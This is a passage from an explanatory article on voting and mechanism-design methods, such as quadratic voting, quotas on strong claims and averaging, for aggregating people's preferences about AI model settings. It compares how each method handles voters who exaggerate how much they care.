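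Neither method changed any of the four results. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez ran 10,000 simulated elections for each method by redrawing voters from their samples. They scored each result from 0% (no better than chance) to 100% (the side with more points wins every proposal).

| | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulations in which a minority won at least one proposal | 35% | 30% |
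| Average score under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Average score under the new method | 85% | 98% |
| Share of simulations with a minority win that lowered welfare | 11% | 31% |

The differences in average scores were not statistically significant. People also concentrated their votes too much under quadratic voting, with 40% putting everything into one strong vote when this was optimal in theory for only 24%. The scores also depend on the points participants gave, and nothing rewarded them for reporting those honestly.

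### Rationing strong claims

A developer can also limit how often each person may claim to care strongly. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) illustrates this with two people making a series of yes-or-no decisions. On each decision, each person is equally likely to have a weak or a strong preference for either side, and a strong preference is worth twice as much as a weak one. The group would like the stronger preference to win, but with only one decision, both people always claim to feel strongly.

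When there are many decisions, the rule requires each person to use each of the four possible answers on exactly a quarter of them. Someone who falsely claims a strong preference on one decision must then understate a strong preference on another, which trades a better chance of winning where they care less for a worse chance where they care more. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows, the results approach those of honest reporting and the gains from coordinated lying shrink to zero.

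The quotas force some false answers because a person's real preferences rarely match them exactly. Suppose a person has an even chance of caring strongly about each setting and must mark exactly half of them as important. On average, they have to give false answers for about two of 24 settings (8%), or about four of 96 (4%).

People may choose to lie more often than the quota requires. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) found that with more than two possible preferences, a lie the quota forces on one decision can make it worthwhile to lie on another. The paper corrected the original proof and showed that the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

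The theory makes assumptions that AI settings may not meet. It requires each person's total benefit to be the sum of their benefits from each setting, which fails if a strong filter makes a strict model less necessary. It also assumes that each person's preferences on one setting are independent of their preferences on other settings and of everyone else's preferences. This is doubtful if people who are strict about one setting tend to be strict about others. With more than two voters, the full method also checks for groups whose answers look coordinated and replaces those answers with random ones, so it could replace honest answers from people who simply share an outlook.

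The developer must also know in advance how often people care strongly, since this determines the quotas. If everyone has the same quota, a carer who depends on the model every day may have to mark settings that matter to them as unimportant.

Equal budgets have the same limitation. They show which settings matter most to each person, which can help a minority that cares intensely about one issue. But they don't show whether one person has more at stake overall than another. If the voters at 70 and 90 cared four times as much as the others about every setting, all five would still spread their points evenly. Every vote would then give the plain median, and the loss of 430 would remain.

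### Averaging and the record so far

Under plain averaging, people who care more can report more extreme numbers, but anyone who wants a higher result gains by reporting a higher number, however little they care. Strategic voting therefore gives the linear median, 40, whether the voters at 70 and 90 lose 1 or 4 per point. Intensity could still affect the average if some people dislike lying and exaggerate only when they care a lot. The average would then give extra influence to people who lie easily as well as to those with strong preferences.

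Researchers have begun to try some of these ballots on questions about AI. According to Penn State, Tanusree Sharma developed InclusiveAI, an online system for discussion and voting, with collaborators at OpenAI and three other universities. In one experiment, researchers used the system to compare quadratic voting with weighted voting among 114 people considering how AI should interpret politically sensitive videos.

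The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that leading AI companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that Collective Constitutional AI, the best-known public vote on a model's principles, offers no formal guarantees and doesn't draw on established results about voting.

The table compares what a developer would need for each method and what it would give up.

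| Method | Can exaggerating intensity pay? | What it needs | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reported weights | Yes, for everyone | Only ballots | Information about intensity, since the result returns to the plain median |
| Weights fixed in advance | No | Someone trusted to measure people's stakes | Equal votes, and differences that the measure misses |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments | Not for a person acting alone | Money, verified identities and an outsider to take the surplus | Equal influence for rich and poor, and protection against groups |
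| Quadratic voting with money | Only slightly in a large electorate | Many voters and verified identities | Exact honesty, and equal influence for rich and poor |
| Equal budgets of votes or credits | Yes, by shifting votes to close contests | Several settings that matter differently to different people | Exact honesty, and differences in people's overall stakes |
| Quotas on strong claims | Less and less as settings are added | Many unrelated settings, and knowledge of how often people care strongly | Accuracy when there are few settings, and differences in people's overall stakes |
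| Plain averaging | Yes, for nearly everyone | Only ballots | Information about intensity, since the result becomes the linear median |
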